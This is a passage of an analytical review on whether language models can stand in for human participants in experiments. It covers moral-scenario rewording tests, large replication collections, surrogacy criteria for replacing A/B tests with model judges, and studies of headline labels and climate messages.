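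|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to *shame* him → to *shave* him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigned to release *wrongfully* convicted prisoners → *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| *Took a shortcut* on the marathon course in order to win → *ran* on it | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Set traps to kill *stray cats* → *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

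The rewording moved people's average rating across the middle of the scale, from ethical to unethical or the reverse, for eight of the 30 scenarios. It did not do this to GPT-4o mini's average for any scenario. The model still rated killing rats 2.37 points higher than killing stray cats, its largest shift in the study.

### A near-perfect correlation beside a lost effect

Rewording is itself a treatment, because participants were randomly assigned to a version. Its effect can be calculated from the published averages for the 30 scenarios. With the original wording, people rated 16 of the acts as good (3.0 on average) and 14 as bad (−2.7 on average). The new wording lowered people's ratings of the good acts by 2.0 points and raised those of the bad acts by 2.4. GPT-4o mini's ratings of the bad acts rose by about 0.65 points, and those of the good acts hardly changed.

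The human effects go in opposite directions for different kinds of act, so they cancel almost exactly across all 30 scenarios. The finding is therefore an interaction between the wording and the kind of act, which is −4.4 points for people and about −0.65 for GPT-4o mini, roughly a seventh of the human figure. A researcher who had validated GPT-4o mini on the original scenarios would have found a correlation of 0.99 with human ratings and then missed most of this interaction.

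That correlation was also easier to achieve than it might seem. None of the original scenarios had an average human rating between −1.9 and 2.3, so the ratings form two distant clusters. A rater who could only answer "good" or "bad" would also have correlated with people at 0.99.

Suppose this rater never noticed the new wording and kept the original labels. By the same calculation, the labels would still correlate at 0.52 with people's ratings of the reworded scenarios, because acts that began as good mostly remained better than acts that began as bad. GPT-4o mini's correlation of 0.53 is therefore hardly any evidence that it took the new wording into account. Llama and Centaur did somewhat better, at 0.64 and 0.61.

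The narrower range of human ratings explains only part of the drop in correlation for the reworded scenarios. The ratings have a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 2.9, which would have lowered a correlation of 0.99 only to about 0.95 if the models' errors had stayed the same size. Noise in the human averages can't explain the rest, since close to 190 people rated each version.

In a fairer comparison, scenario by scenario, GPT-4o mini's changes correlated with people's at about 0.48, so its ratings partly tracked which rewordings mattered. But the changes were far too small. For each additional point by which people's ratings rose, the model's rose by only 0.12.

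The evidence against Llama and Centaur is weaker. Their ratings changed on average by more than half as much as people's, although this figure also counts changes in the wrong direction. Schröder and colleagues correlated ratings of the reworded scenarios with ratings of the originals. The correlation was 0.54 for people, 0.80 for Llama and 0.83 for Centaur, but neither model differed significantly from people after a correction for multiple tests. They also tested whether one regression line could predict both human and model ratings of the reworded scenarios from ratings of the originals. Separate lines for people and the model fitted significantly better for both Llama (*p* = 0.007) and Centaur (*p* = 0.003).

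### Leakage

Training-data leakage may have inflated the correlations for the original scenarios, which came from published papers. A model could match a human rating because its training data included that rating or people's discussions of the same act. Researchers mostly run experiments with new materials, where neither would help the model predict the ratings.

Schröder and colleagues think something like this explains the near-perfect correlations. They argue that the original scenarios consist of word sequences that are common in the training data, and that models generalise to text with similar words rather than similar meaning. If so, a model should treat "shave him" much like "shame him", as GPT-4o mini did.

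Some evidence counts against simple memorisation. Dillion and colleagues ran leakage checks and concluded that GPT-3.5 had not merely memorised the scenarios. Trott's contamination check also counted against leakage as the explanation for GPT-4's agreement with word norms. Schröder and colleagues put all the original scenarios into a common format, so the models were often given wording that differed from the published text, and the correlations between model and human ratings remained at 0.97 or above.

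The rewording test can't distinguish leakage from careless reading, because a model that recalls a stored rating and a model that reads carelessly would both give the shaved elder a low score. Testing ordinary new scenarios would help, since leakage should lower agreement on those as well, while careless reading should lower it mainly where one word reverses the meaning.

### How far the result generalises

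Schröder and colleagues conclude that psychologists should not use language models as participants, but their data support a narrower conclusion. They used only thirty scenarios and wrote the new versions to expose a particular weakness. The average loss in this study is therefore not an estimate of the loss in a typical experiment, where the manipulation may be much easier to notice than a changed letter.

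Some of the new scenarios are also very odd. In one, a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another, someone closes the elevator door before an elderly mosquito can get in. People disagreed more about the reworded version in 28 of the 30 cases, and all 30 average ratings moved toward the middle of the scale or past it. Puzzlement may explain part of this movement, since someone who can't make sense of a sentence has a good reason to choose a neutral rating. But GPT-4o mini also failed on ordinary sentences, such as those about the prisoners and the marathon.

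The prompt, which included example ratings that people did not see, may have contributed too. If most of the examples described clearly good or clearly bad acts, they could have encouraged the models to treat every new act as one or the other. The study reports results for only one prompt, and *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) cites evidence that even seemingly irrelevant formatting can strongly affect a model's answers.

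Models can also react too strongly to a change in wording. Schröder and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Garcia and colleagues in which the framing of moral scenarios shifted models' judgments more than people's. Whether models react too little or too much may therefore depend on the kind of change, which makes the error hard to correct without human data.

### Centaur after the rewording test

Fine-tuning on psychology experiments did not visibly help Centaur on the reworded scenarios. Its correlation with human ratings was slightly lower than Llama's, and its average change was slightly larger.

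Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), a team that includes some of Centaur's developers, tested the model again in a larger project, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled data from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments and measured how much probability models gave to each person's actual responses. Centaur predicted people better than the comparison model did on tasks absent from its training data, with an average *d* of 0.28. The paper does not discuss the rewording test.

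The two results are compatible, because a model can predict responses better on average and still miss how a particular change in the text affects them. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, show one way this can happen. They removed the instructions from the four tasks on which Centaur predicted people best, leaving only the record of what participants saw and chose. In another condition, they told the model always to answer "J".

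Centaur still predicted people's choices better than specialised cognitive models on all four tasks, even though following the misleading instruction would have ruined its predictions. It did worse than with the original instructions, so the text had some effect. Liu and Ding suggest that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. A list of moral scenarios, each with its own rating, has few such patterns.

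### Newer models

GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and GPT-3.5 is older. Models available in late 2026 are much better at understanding text, so they may well distinguish shaving an elder from shaming him. The AI company Imbue saw such an improvement when it retried an earlier set of reworded moral scenarios with GPT-4. The model got most of them right, although it still classified one inch to the right of the bridge of the nose as a safe place to poke someone. Imbue's human evaluators also made many mistakes, often because they misread the scenarios.

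A model that reads more accurately than people will not necessarily reproduce their ratings. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday problems, some of which differed by one word. If the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, people correctly say that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table, many fail to choose "colder". Models tended to make the same errors. Gemma 4 12B matched people best. It was right 61% of the time, compared with 71% for people, but its results correlated with human accuracy at 0.89 across types of problem.

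The frontier models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were right 90% and 87% of the time but matched people's answers less well. In an experiment on such wording, these models could show a larger effect than people do, whereas GPT-4o mini showed a smaller one. Studdiford and Lupyan also gave some of the problems twice to a second group of 70 people, who tended to repeat their errors, so inattention alone doesn't explain the human results.

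Training models to act as assistants may widen the gap further. Binz and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to act as assistants or to reason. Each generation of Alibaba's Qwen base models predicted human responses better than the last. But the assistant versions predicted them less well than their base models, and this difference grew from *d* = 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These are small effects averaged over many experiments, and we can't tell from them how a new assistant would rate the 30 scenarios.

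The closest evidence on moral judgment comes from *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), which compared five models with human samples. In the scenario, a doctor discovers that a colleague is defrauding a health insurer. Depending on the condition, the doctor says nothing, reports the fraud inside the hospital, reports it to a regulator or tells a newspaper. As the title indicates, the models' moral judgments resembled people's, but their ratings of the doctor's motives did not.

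*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) extended this work to Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and two smaller Claude models in October 2026. Its title again describes a systematic difference from people, this time in the motives that models attribute to characters. But the scenarios differ obviously in what a character does, so they don't test whether a model detects one altered word.

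Nobody appears to have repeated Schröder and colleagues' test with models from late 2026, so the size of the failure today is unknown. Repeating it would require new rewordings, because the existing ones have been online with their human ratings since 2025 and may now also be in the training data.

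## Large collections of experiments repeated with models

Several teams have repeated dozens or even hundreds of published experiments with models and counted how many gave the same result. These counts estimate how often models miss an effect, which a single experiment cannot show. The count depends on whether a match requires only an effect in the same direction or, as in most of the large collections, statistical significance too. Some collections also include effects that were not significant in people, which count as reproduced if they are not significant in the model either.

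### Language experiments

In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2024) repeated twelve psycholinguistic experiments with ChatGPT and Vicuna, a small open-weight model. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data, and presented every item to each model 1,000 times. ChatGPT reproduced the human pattern in ten experiments and Vicuna in seven.

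People tend to match made-up words such as "maluma" with round shapes and words such as "takete" with spiky ones. ChatGPT chose the round shape for 79% of the round-sounding words and 49% of the spiky-sounding ones. Vicuna chose it for 38% and 32%. Both differences are statistically significant, so both models count as reproducing the human result, but ChatGPT's difference is five times as large.

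People also prefer the shorter of two near-synonyms, such as "math" over "mathematics", when the rest of the sentence makes the meaning predictable. ChatGPT chose the shorter word 26% of the time after predictive sentences and 20% after neutral ones. This effect is in the same direction as people's, and the six-point gap is the same size as Vicuna's for the shapes, but it counts as a failure because *p* was 0.10, compared with 0.02 for Vicuna. Going by the reported percentages, if effects only had to be in the same direction as people's, ChatGPT would have passed eleven experiments and Vicuna ten, leaving little difference between them.

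One of ChatGPT's failures doesn't depend on the rule. In "The ranger killed the dangerous poacher with the rifle", people are more likely to think that the poacher has the rifle if the text has mentioned two poachers, because the phrase then identifies which one was killed. ChatGPT chose this reading 6% of the time whether there were two poachers or one.

In acceptability experiments, asking which of two sentences is better tests the direction of a difference. In *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm*, Liu and Reiter (2026) gave five models 1,184 pairs of sentences in which linguists had judged one sentence to be better. An earlier study had collected choices from 307 native English speakers. People typically chose the linguists' preferred sentence about 93% of the time, and most of the models did so more often. Across eleven types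 of grammatical phenomena, the models' success rates correlated with people's at 0.63 to 0.92, depending on the model and prompt.

A model that agrees more with linguists can agree less with ordinary speakers. For many pairs of sentences, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS chose the expected one almost every time, so researchers couldn't use their answers to tell which contrasts people find subtle. People had most trouble with ellipsis, where a sentence leaves words out, while the models had most trouble with binding, the rules for what words such as "himself" can refer to. A study using these models in place of people would therefore reach a different conclusion about which part of grammar is hardest.

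Liu and Reiter also measured the Wasserstein distance between the models' success rates and people's, which is the average amount one set of values must move to match the other. With the most detailed prompt, Claude's rates correlated better with people's than GPT-OSS's did (0.79 compared with 0.63), but their distance from people's was twice as large (0.042 compared with 0.021).

### Hundreds of effects in psychology and marketing

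The largest of these collections, *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024), repeated 156 experiments from psychology and management in which participants read a scenario and answered questions about it. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues, 2024) tested 133 findings from 45 experiments on media messages published in the *Journal of Marketing*. It matched the size and makeup of each original sample and showed its 19,447 simulated participants the original texts and images.

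| | Cui and colleagues | Yeykelis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek v3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Main effects reproduced | 73–81% | 76% |
| Interactions reproduced | 46–63% | 27% |
| Effects not significant in people but significant in the model | 68–83% | 58% |

The 58% in the last row is 14 of the 24 findings whose original *p* value was above 0.1. A main effect is the effect of one manipulation averaged over the other conditions.

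The success rate for main effects looks much less impressive beside the last row. In Cui and colleagues' data, the models reproduced roughly 77% of the effects that people had shown, but they also produced significant effects in roughly 75% of the cases where people had shown none. Suppose a researcher tests 200 hypotheses, of which 100 are true of people. At these rates, the model would confirm 77 of the true hypotheses and give significant results for 75 of the false ones. Even if half of those 75 results went against the hypothesis, about 38 false confirmations would remain, a third of all the confirmations.

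A more favorable explanation, from Cui and colleagues, is that the models' data contain less noise and could reveal real effects that the human studies were too small to detect. This may explain some of the cases, but only larger human studies could show how many.

Whether a finding is reproduced also depends on the strength of the original evidence. Yeykelis and colleagues reproduced 83% of the findings with an original *p* value below 0.001, but only 57% (21 of 37) of those with a *p* value between 0.001 and 0.05. Findings that barely reached significance are less likely to be real.

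In both collections, models reproduced interactions less often than main effects. Interactions are also harder to replicate with human participants because they need larger samples, and Yeykelis and colleagues suggest that context influences them more. Whether a success rate of 46% to 63% is good depends on how often the models produced any significant interaction. If they nearly always did, guessing the direction would have scored close to 50%. Hoq and Weninger likewise conclude from their headline experiment that models can recover an effect's direction but not necessarily how much it varies across groups.

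The models also exaggerated effects. Cui and colleagues compare sizes with Fisher's *z*, a transformation of a correlation *r*:

$$z=\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

The models' values were about two to three times the human ones. If the human effect were *r* = 0.2, or a Cohen's *d* of about 0.4 with equal groups, the model would give a *d* between 0.8 and 1.3. The models' narrow range of answers explains part of this inflation, because it raises a standardised effect even when the raw difference is right. But published human effects are often too large themselves, because journals favor significant results, so a model that matched people in general should tend to produce smaller effects than the published ones.

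Success was significantly lower for studies of race, gender and ethics. Similarly, *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a project in which GPT-4 predicted the outcomes of 319 field experiments, which test people in everyday settings. It was right about 78% of the time, but less often for studies of gender or of non-Western settings. Overall success rates therefore overstate how well models do on these kinds of studies.

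Yeykelis and colleagues also used simulated participants to explore when a finding no longer holds. In one of their marketing experiments, people preferred a camera if its maker had developed it with a university. The model reproduced this preference, which largely remained after five changes to how the study recruited or rewarded participants. The preference disappeared when the simulated participants were aged 18 to 22, aged 65 to 80, or from the rural Deep South. The researchers suggest plausible reasons, such as older people worrying about whether they could operate a complex camera. But nobody ran these versions with people, so the differences could equally come from the model's stereotypes about these groups.

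### Comparison with human replications

By these counts, models reproduce published findings more often than replications with people do. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* found that about half of the papers replicated in new human samples, judged by whether the result was significant. Yeykelis and colleagues cite a replication rate of 39% for an earlier project in psychology.

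A higher replication rate does not necessarily mean that models match human behavior better. Suppose 49 of 100 published effects appear again in new participants, and a model reproduces 76. At least 27 of the effects the model reproduces did not appear in the new participants. This is only an illustration, because the real figures come from different sets of studies. Some of the missing effects may be real, since some human replications fail because their samples are too small. But the model may also have learned from the research literature what psychologists expect to find, or the materials may make the hypothesis easy to guess.

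Yeykelis and colleagues checked whether Claude had memorised the papers. It reported no knowledge of them when asked directly. For five of the articles, they also asked it to pick the original wording from among close paraphrases, and it mostly picked wrongly. These results make memorisation less likely, but they can't rule out that the model reproduces the field's general expectations.

Comparing models with new human data avoids much of this problem. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* used nine experiments in operations management that independent teams had already repeated at several sites with large human samples. Models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families largely reproduced the results of the hypothesis tests. For instance, the models ordered more stock when they had to finance it themselves than when customers financed it, and set higher minimum prices in auctions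 with more bidders.

The models' answers were often distributed differently from the human ones, partly because they varied too much or too little. Adjusting settings such as temperature reduced the mismatch fairly consistently, while asking the models to reason step by step helped in some experiments and hurt in others. A researcher who only wants to know whether financing affects orders could ignore the mismatch, but it would matter to a company simulating its warehouses, because shortages depend on unusually small orders as well as the average one.

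### Scoring direction and size separately

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, also tried to avoid testing models on findings that don't hold in people. From 12 classic studies, they scored only the 45 hypotheses that later human studies or meta-analyses support, either directly or through evidence for the broader effect. They ran ten models with four kinds of prompt, ranging from no description of the participant to a detailed backstory, and generated 6,588 simulated participants for each combination of model and prompt.

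Their first score avoids a strict significance threshold. For each test, they estimate how probable a positive, a negative and a null effect are, once from the human results (*h*) and once from the model's (*a*). The score is the probability that the two agree:

$$\pi_{h,+}\pi_{a,+}+\pi_{h,-}\pi_{a,-}+\pi_{h,0}\pi_{a,0}$$

If the probabilities of a positive effect and no effect are 0.95 and 0.05 based on the human results, and 0.10 and 0.90 based on the model's, the score is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.14. Average scores, with each study weighted equally, ranged from 0.36 to 0.59, so even the best combination of model and prompt would be expected to reach the human conclusion on only about 59% of the tests.

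Richer descriptions did not reliably help. With a backstory, Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 0.50 to 0.67 on studies of individual cognition but fell from 0.51 to 0.20 on games in which players' choices affect one another. A prompt that raises a model's score on one kind of experiment may therefore lower it on another. Several of the models were small or inexpensive, such as GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger models might do better.

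The second score compares effect sizes using Lin's concordance coefficient, which in its basic form is

$$\frac{2\rho\sigma_h\sigma_a}{\sigma_h^2+\sigma_a^2+(\mu_h-\mu_a)^2}$$

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the human and model effects, and *μ* and *σ* are their averages and standard deviations. The concordance is 1 only if the effects are identical. Suppose the human effects average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and each model effect is three times as large. The correlation is perfect, but the concordance is only 0.35. The highest concordance any combination reached was 0.29.

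This comparison can penalize an accurate model because it scores models against the effect sizes of the original studies. For example, one original study tested whether people offer more money when the recipient can reject the offer, and found a *d* of 1.58. Two later sources put the effect at about 0.4, so a model that gave 0.4 would lose points for agreeing with the later evidence.

Training on experimental data may reduce these errors. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, which improved the models' predictions of how people answer in unseen studies (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*). The most recent attempt is Chiron, a November 2026 model that Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*. For the part of its training that covers experiments,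 they created artificial respondents whose answers match the published averages, standard deviations and treatment effects of 63 studies.

Chiron correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 90.5% of 42 comparisons from 15 studies held out of its training. Its average error in Cohen's *d* was 0.22, compared with 1.25 to 3.90 for frontier models. Frontier models evidently still exaggerate effects, as Cui and colleagues found older models did.

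An error of 0.22 is still about as large as what is conventionally called a small effect, so Chiron's estimates would be of little use where the human effect is that small. The figure rests on only 25 effects from eight studies. And since the training data reproduce published effect sizes, a model that learns them perfectly will also learn any exaggeration in them.

### Correlations between effects

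In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues measured the correlation between predicted and actual effects instead of counting successes. They used 70 preregistered survey experiments with nationally representative American samples, which avoids much of the bias in published findings. GPT-4 simulated the participants' responses, and the differences between conditions gave its predicted effects. Across 476 effects, the correlation was 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters' predictions.

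Leakage doesn't seem to explain the high correlation, because it remained high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended. But the predicted effects were systematically too large. A second archive contained 606 effects from 15 very large studies that each compared many treatments. The correlation there was lower, though similar to that of pooled expert forecasts.

A model can predict effects without simulating participants. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked models to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual effect sizes, compared with 0.87 for 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

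A correlation between human and model effects can help researchers correct a model's next estimate. If past human effects were typically half as large as the model's, they could halve the estimate, but it would still be considerably uncertain. With a correlation of 0.85, the standard deviation of the prediction errors is √(1 − 0.85²), or 53%, of the standard deviation of the human effects. If human effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 in units of *d*, a rescaled prediction has a 95% range of roughly ±0.2. This is precise enough to find promising large effects, but not to distinguish an effect of 0.1 from none.

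A high correlation can also come from the signs alone. Suppose human effects have an average magnitude of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and half are positive and half negative. A model always gets the sign right but draws the magnitude at random from the same distribution. The two sets of effects correlate at 0.9, even though the model's magnitudes are unrelated to the human ones. If researchers relabeled the conditions so that every human effect was positive, the correlation would fall to zero. Studies that report such correlations should therefore also report how well the model predicts magnitudes.

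### Predicting effects across experiments

In the breast cancer trials described earlier, treatment effects on tumor disappearance hardly predicted effects on later relapses, so tumor disappearance lacked trial-level surrogacy. A model's ratings need trial-level surrogacy to replace human outcomes in new experiments.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies this idea to software companies. Before changing a product built on a language model, a company often has another model score the new version's outputs. It can then release the change, abandon it or test it on users in a randomized experiment (an A/B test). The scores can replace the A/B test only if changes in the scores have predicted changes in users' behavior for similar interventions.

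Schultzberg proves that this trial-level surrogacy is logically independent of the Prentice criterion, under which the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome once the surrogate is known. Two simple cases with headlines show why:

- In every experiment, the model's rating of a headline fully determines the average human rating, so the Prentice criterion holds. But in half of the experiments human ratings rise with the model's, and in the other half they fall. A new increase in the model's ratings then says nothing about whether human ratings will rise.
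- Within each condition, human and model ratings are unrelated. But every treatment raises both averages by the same amount. The Prentice criterion fails, yet the model's effect is exactly the human effect in every experiment.

Even a model with no item-level correlation could therefore, in principle, be a perfect guide to treatment effects.

#### Noise and pooling

To learn how well one set of effects predicts another, researchers need many past experiments, each of which estimates its effects with some error. Sampling error makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's example, a straight line through the true effects on the model's score explains 60% of the variance in the true effects on users (*R*² = 0.6). The true effects on the score have a variance of 4, and sampling error adds 1. The true effects on users have a variance of 0.09, and sampling error adds another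 0.09. The observed value is then

$$R^2_{\text{observed}}=\frac{4}{4+1}\times\frac{0.09}{0.09+0.09}\times 0.6=0.8\times 0.5\times 0.6=0.24$$

Experimenters usually report their standard errors, so an analyst can subtract the variance due to sampling error. Without this correction, the score would look nearly useless. The correction works well on average, but individual estimates can still be far off with only 200 past experiments and noisy effects.

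Even with the true relationship of 0.6, the model's scores could replace only 20% of the A/B tests. If the company accepts a 10% risk of releasing a change that doesn't help users, it can release changes that raise the model's score by at least 2.94 points. At the same risk of error, it can abandon changes that lower the score by at least 3.02 points. Changes that fall between these thresholds still need an A/B test.

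Pooling different kinds of intervention can create the opposite error. Schultzberg constructs two classes of intervention where the score predicts nothing within either class (*R*² = 0) but has an *R*² of 0.81 when they are combined. This happens if one class has larger average effects on both outcomes. The same could happen in a varied archive of social science experiments, where a model might predict which topics produce larger effects but not which treatment works best within a topic.

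A company that releases every high-scoring change without an A/B test also can't tell if high scores stop predicting better results. Schultzberg recommends still testing a random share of those changes.

#### A judge that reverses an improvement

Sampling error shrinks as the company scores more outputs, but differential error does not. In another of Schultzberg's examples, a change raises the share of good answers from 63% to 65%. The judging model recognises 90% of the good answers and 95% of the bad ones from the old version. It is equally accurate on the new version's bad answers, but recognises only 87% of its good ones. The share of answers that it passes is

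$$\text{old version: }0.90\times 0.63+0.05\times 0.37=58.55\%$$

$$\text{new version: }0.87\times 0.65+0.05\times 0.35=58.30\%$$

A real improvement of 2 points appears as a decline of 0.25. A judge equally accurate on both versions would have shown an improvement of 1.7 points, which is too small but has the right sign.

#### Headlines and clicks

Schultzberg tried the full method on A/B tests from the Upworthy Research Archive, in which a news site showed visitors different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. GPT-4o mini rated how clearly each headline conveyed what the reader would get. Across 183 headline changes, the effect on this rating explained only 2.3% of the variance in the effect on clicks after correcting for noise, a correlation of about 0.15. To release a headline without a test at a 10% risk, the rating would have had to rise by 134 points, which is impossible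 on its 100-point scale.

Both effects had fairly precise estimates, so noise does not explain the weak relationship. A vague headline can attract clicks because it withholds information, so the result is evidence against using this clarity rating to predict clicks, not against models in general. A rating of how likely people are to click might have predicted clicks better.

### Conditions for replacing users with simulated ones

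*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) presents a related framework for A/B tests in which simulated users replace real ones. It treats a simulated user's response as a surrogate for a real user's. The researcher first uses human data to estimate the expected human response for each model response and type of user, then uses these estimates to convert new simulated users' responses into predicted human responses. The difference in average predicted response between the two versions being tested estimates the effect on real users.

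The estimate is right if two conditions hold, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy is the Prentice criterion, applied within each type of user. Comparability requires that the relationship learned from the human data also holds for the new simulated users, and that the human data cover the kinds of response the simulated users give. The model's answers don't have to match people's, since the calibration can correct a difference in scale.

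The invented headlines from the start show how surrogacy can fail. The credibility label raises the average human rating by 0.5 points and the average model rating by 2. A straight line fitted to all eight pairs of ratings has a slope of 0.71, so calibration reduces the model's effect from 2 points to 1.4, still nearly three times the human effect. This happens because the line mostly reflects differences between headlines, which change human and model ratings by similar amounts, whereas the label changes human ratings much less than model ratings.

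Persson and colleagues propose a test that can detect this. If surrogacy holds, the average gap between human and predicted ratings should be zero in each condition after calibration. In the example, human ratings are 0.46 points higher than predicted without the label and 0.46 points lower with it, so with enough ratings the test would reject surrogacy. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test can only use treatments that people have already received, and the next treatment may work differently.

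Random variation in a model's answers also causes error by making the calibration line too flat. In a deliberately extreme simulation with a true effect of 0.30, the average estimate was 0.02 with one answer per simulated user and 0.28 with 200 answers averaged per user.

Their check on comparability allows a large error in the worst case, even when the human and simulated samples differ only slightly. Suppose the outcome is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and the two samples differ in 5% of their distribution in each condition. Their formula then guarantees only that the error in the effect is at most 20 percentage points, which is far larger than the effect of most changes to a website. The limit is deliberately cautious, and stronger assumptions would lower it.

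In Persson and colleagues' own analysis of the Upworthy data, the model's raw output recovered 39% of the human treatment effect, and a flexible calibration corrected the shortfall. In Cui and colleagues' scenarios, by contrast, the standardised effects were two to three times too large, so researchers can't correct model effects with a single factor. They can confirm that a calibration holds for a new kind of intervention only by collecting human outcomes. Persson and colleagues therefore call tests on model responses "correct only by assumption", and note that the assumptions are hardest to defend where replacing people would save the most.

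## Randomized experiments analysed identically for human and simulated participants

Most of the large collections record only whether a model reproduced a published result. A researcher who has the participants' individual answers can run the whole analysis on them and then repeat it on a model's answers. Hoq and Weninger did this for their experiment with political headlines, and Li and Ji did it for a far larger one on climate change. In both studies, each real participant had a simulated counterpart in the same experimental condition.

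### Credibility labels on political headlines

In Hoq and Weninger's experiment, 522 people rated headlines with or without an AI-generated accuracy label. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and two small open-weight models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.2 3B, then rated the same headlines in the role of each participant. The prompts left out each headline's political leaning, which the participants did not see either.

The researchers used the leaning only in the analysis. A mixed-effects regression compared headlines that favored the participant's own side, the other side or neither. People rated neutral headlines most accurate. They rated headlines favoring their own side 0.70 points lower and headlines favoring the other side 1.20 points lower, a partisan gap of 0.50 points.

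The researchers then used an analysis of variance to measure the overall effect of the labels and how much it differed by political affiliation, both as partial eta squared. For each headline and political group, they also subtracted the average rating without a label from the average with one. They correlated the resulting 63 changes, evidently from 21 headlines and three political groups, with the changes in each model's ratings.

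| Rater | Partisan gap | Gap relative to people | Label effect (partial η²) | Label × affiliation (partial η²) | Correlation with people's 63 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | – | 0.003 | 0.002 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.002 | near 0 | 0.861 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.851 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.168 | 0.011 | 0.716 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemma do equally well on the correlation in the last column. With 63 changes, the 95% interval around 0.861 runs from roughly 0.78 to 0.91, so a difference of 0.01 is not meaningful. A researcher choosing between them by correlation might well pick Gemma, which is free to download, and would then find a partisan gap about a third the size of the human one. Llama's correlation of 0.716 would look respectable in many norming studies, but its ratings show no partisan gap.

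These results are compatible because the correlation measures reactions to the labels, while the partisan gap depends on how the participant's politics affect the ratings. A model can achieve a high correlation by raising its rating when the label is favorable and lowering it when the label is unfavorable, without using anything about the participant. So even a correlation between effects, which is more relevant than one between ratings, is evidence only for the effects used to calculate it.

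Partial eta squared needs some care too. Llama's figure for the labels is 56 times the human one, but the measure is a share of variance, which grows roughly with the square of a small effect. For two groups of equal size, the conversion to Cohen's *d* is approximately

$$d=2\sqrt{\frac{\eta^2}{1-\eta^2}}$$

This gives about 0.11 for people and 0.90 for Llama, so Llama's effect is about eight times as large. The similar figures for people and GPT-5.2 are also weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. The effect is an average over favorable and unfavorable labels, so a model that overreacted to both could still show a small net effect. If GPT-5.2's ratings vary less than people's within each condition, the same partial eta squared would mean a smaller shift in points for GPT-5.2. The 63 changes are better evidence, and GPT-5.2's were close to people's in both size and pattern.

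Hoq and Weninger conclude that GPT-5.2 comes closest to the human results, which is true of the partisan gap and the changes in rating. But none of the models reproduced how the effect of the labels depended on political affiliation. In people, this interaction was about two-thirds as large as the main effect, measured by partial eta squared. It almost vanished in GPT-5.2 and was four to five times too large in the other two models. A study of whether labels affect liberals and conservatives differently would have produced wrong results with any of the three. Hoq and Weninger also write that all three models detected the direction of the partisan effects, but their figures for Llama contradict this.

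Two of the three models are small, so the study provides little evidence about how capable models differ from one another. GPT-5.2's result is encouraging for this task, but the study used only one prompt and one experiment.

### Climate messages in 62 countries

Li and Ji's main data come from an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Each person received one of 11 interventions or none. One intervention stated that 99% of expert climate scientists agree that human activity is the main cause of climate change. Another asked participants to write a letter to a child who would read it in 25 years. Afterwards, participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies. As a measure of action, they could also complete a task that led to the planting of up to eight trees. Li and Ji put all three outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100.

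Three inexpensive models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) answered as each participant. Their prompts gave the person's age, gender, country, education, possessions and politics, along with their estimate of how many climate scientists think humans are causing climate change. For comparison, Li and Ji fitted two kinds of regression to the human data, using the same background information.

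They then measured two errors. The individual error is the average absolute difference between a person's answer and the predicted answer. The treatment-effect error is the absolute difference between the human effect and the predicted effect, averaged over countries and interventions.

| | Individual error | Treatment-effect error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 23.0 | 4.4 |
| LASSO regression | 23.7 | 4.3 |
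| GPT-4o mini | 24.3 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 24.5 | 8.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 26.1 | 9.1 |

On average, the language models' error was 1.07 times that of the regressions for individual answers, but 2.10 times for treatment effects. Someone who checked only the individual answers would have thought the two approaches almost equally good.

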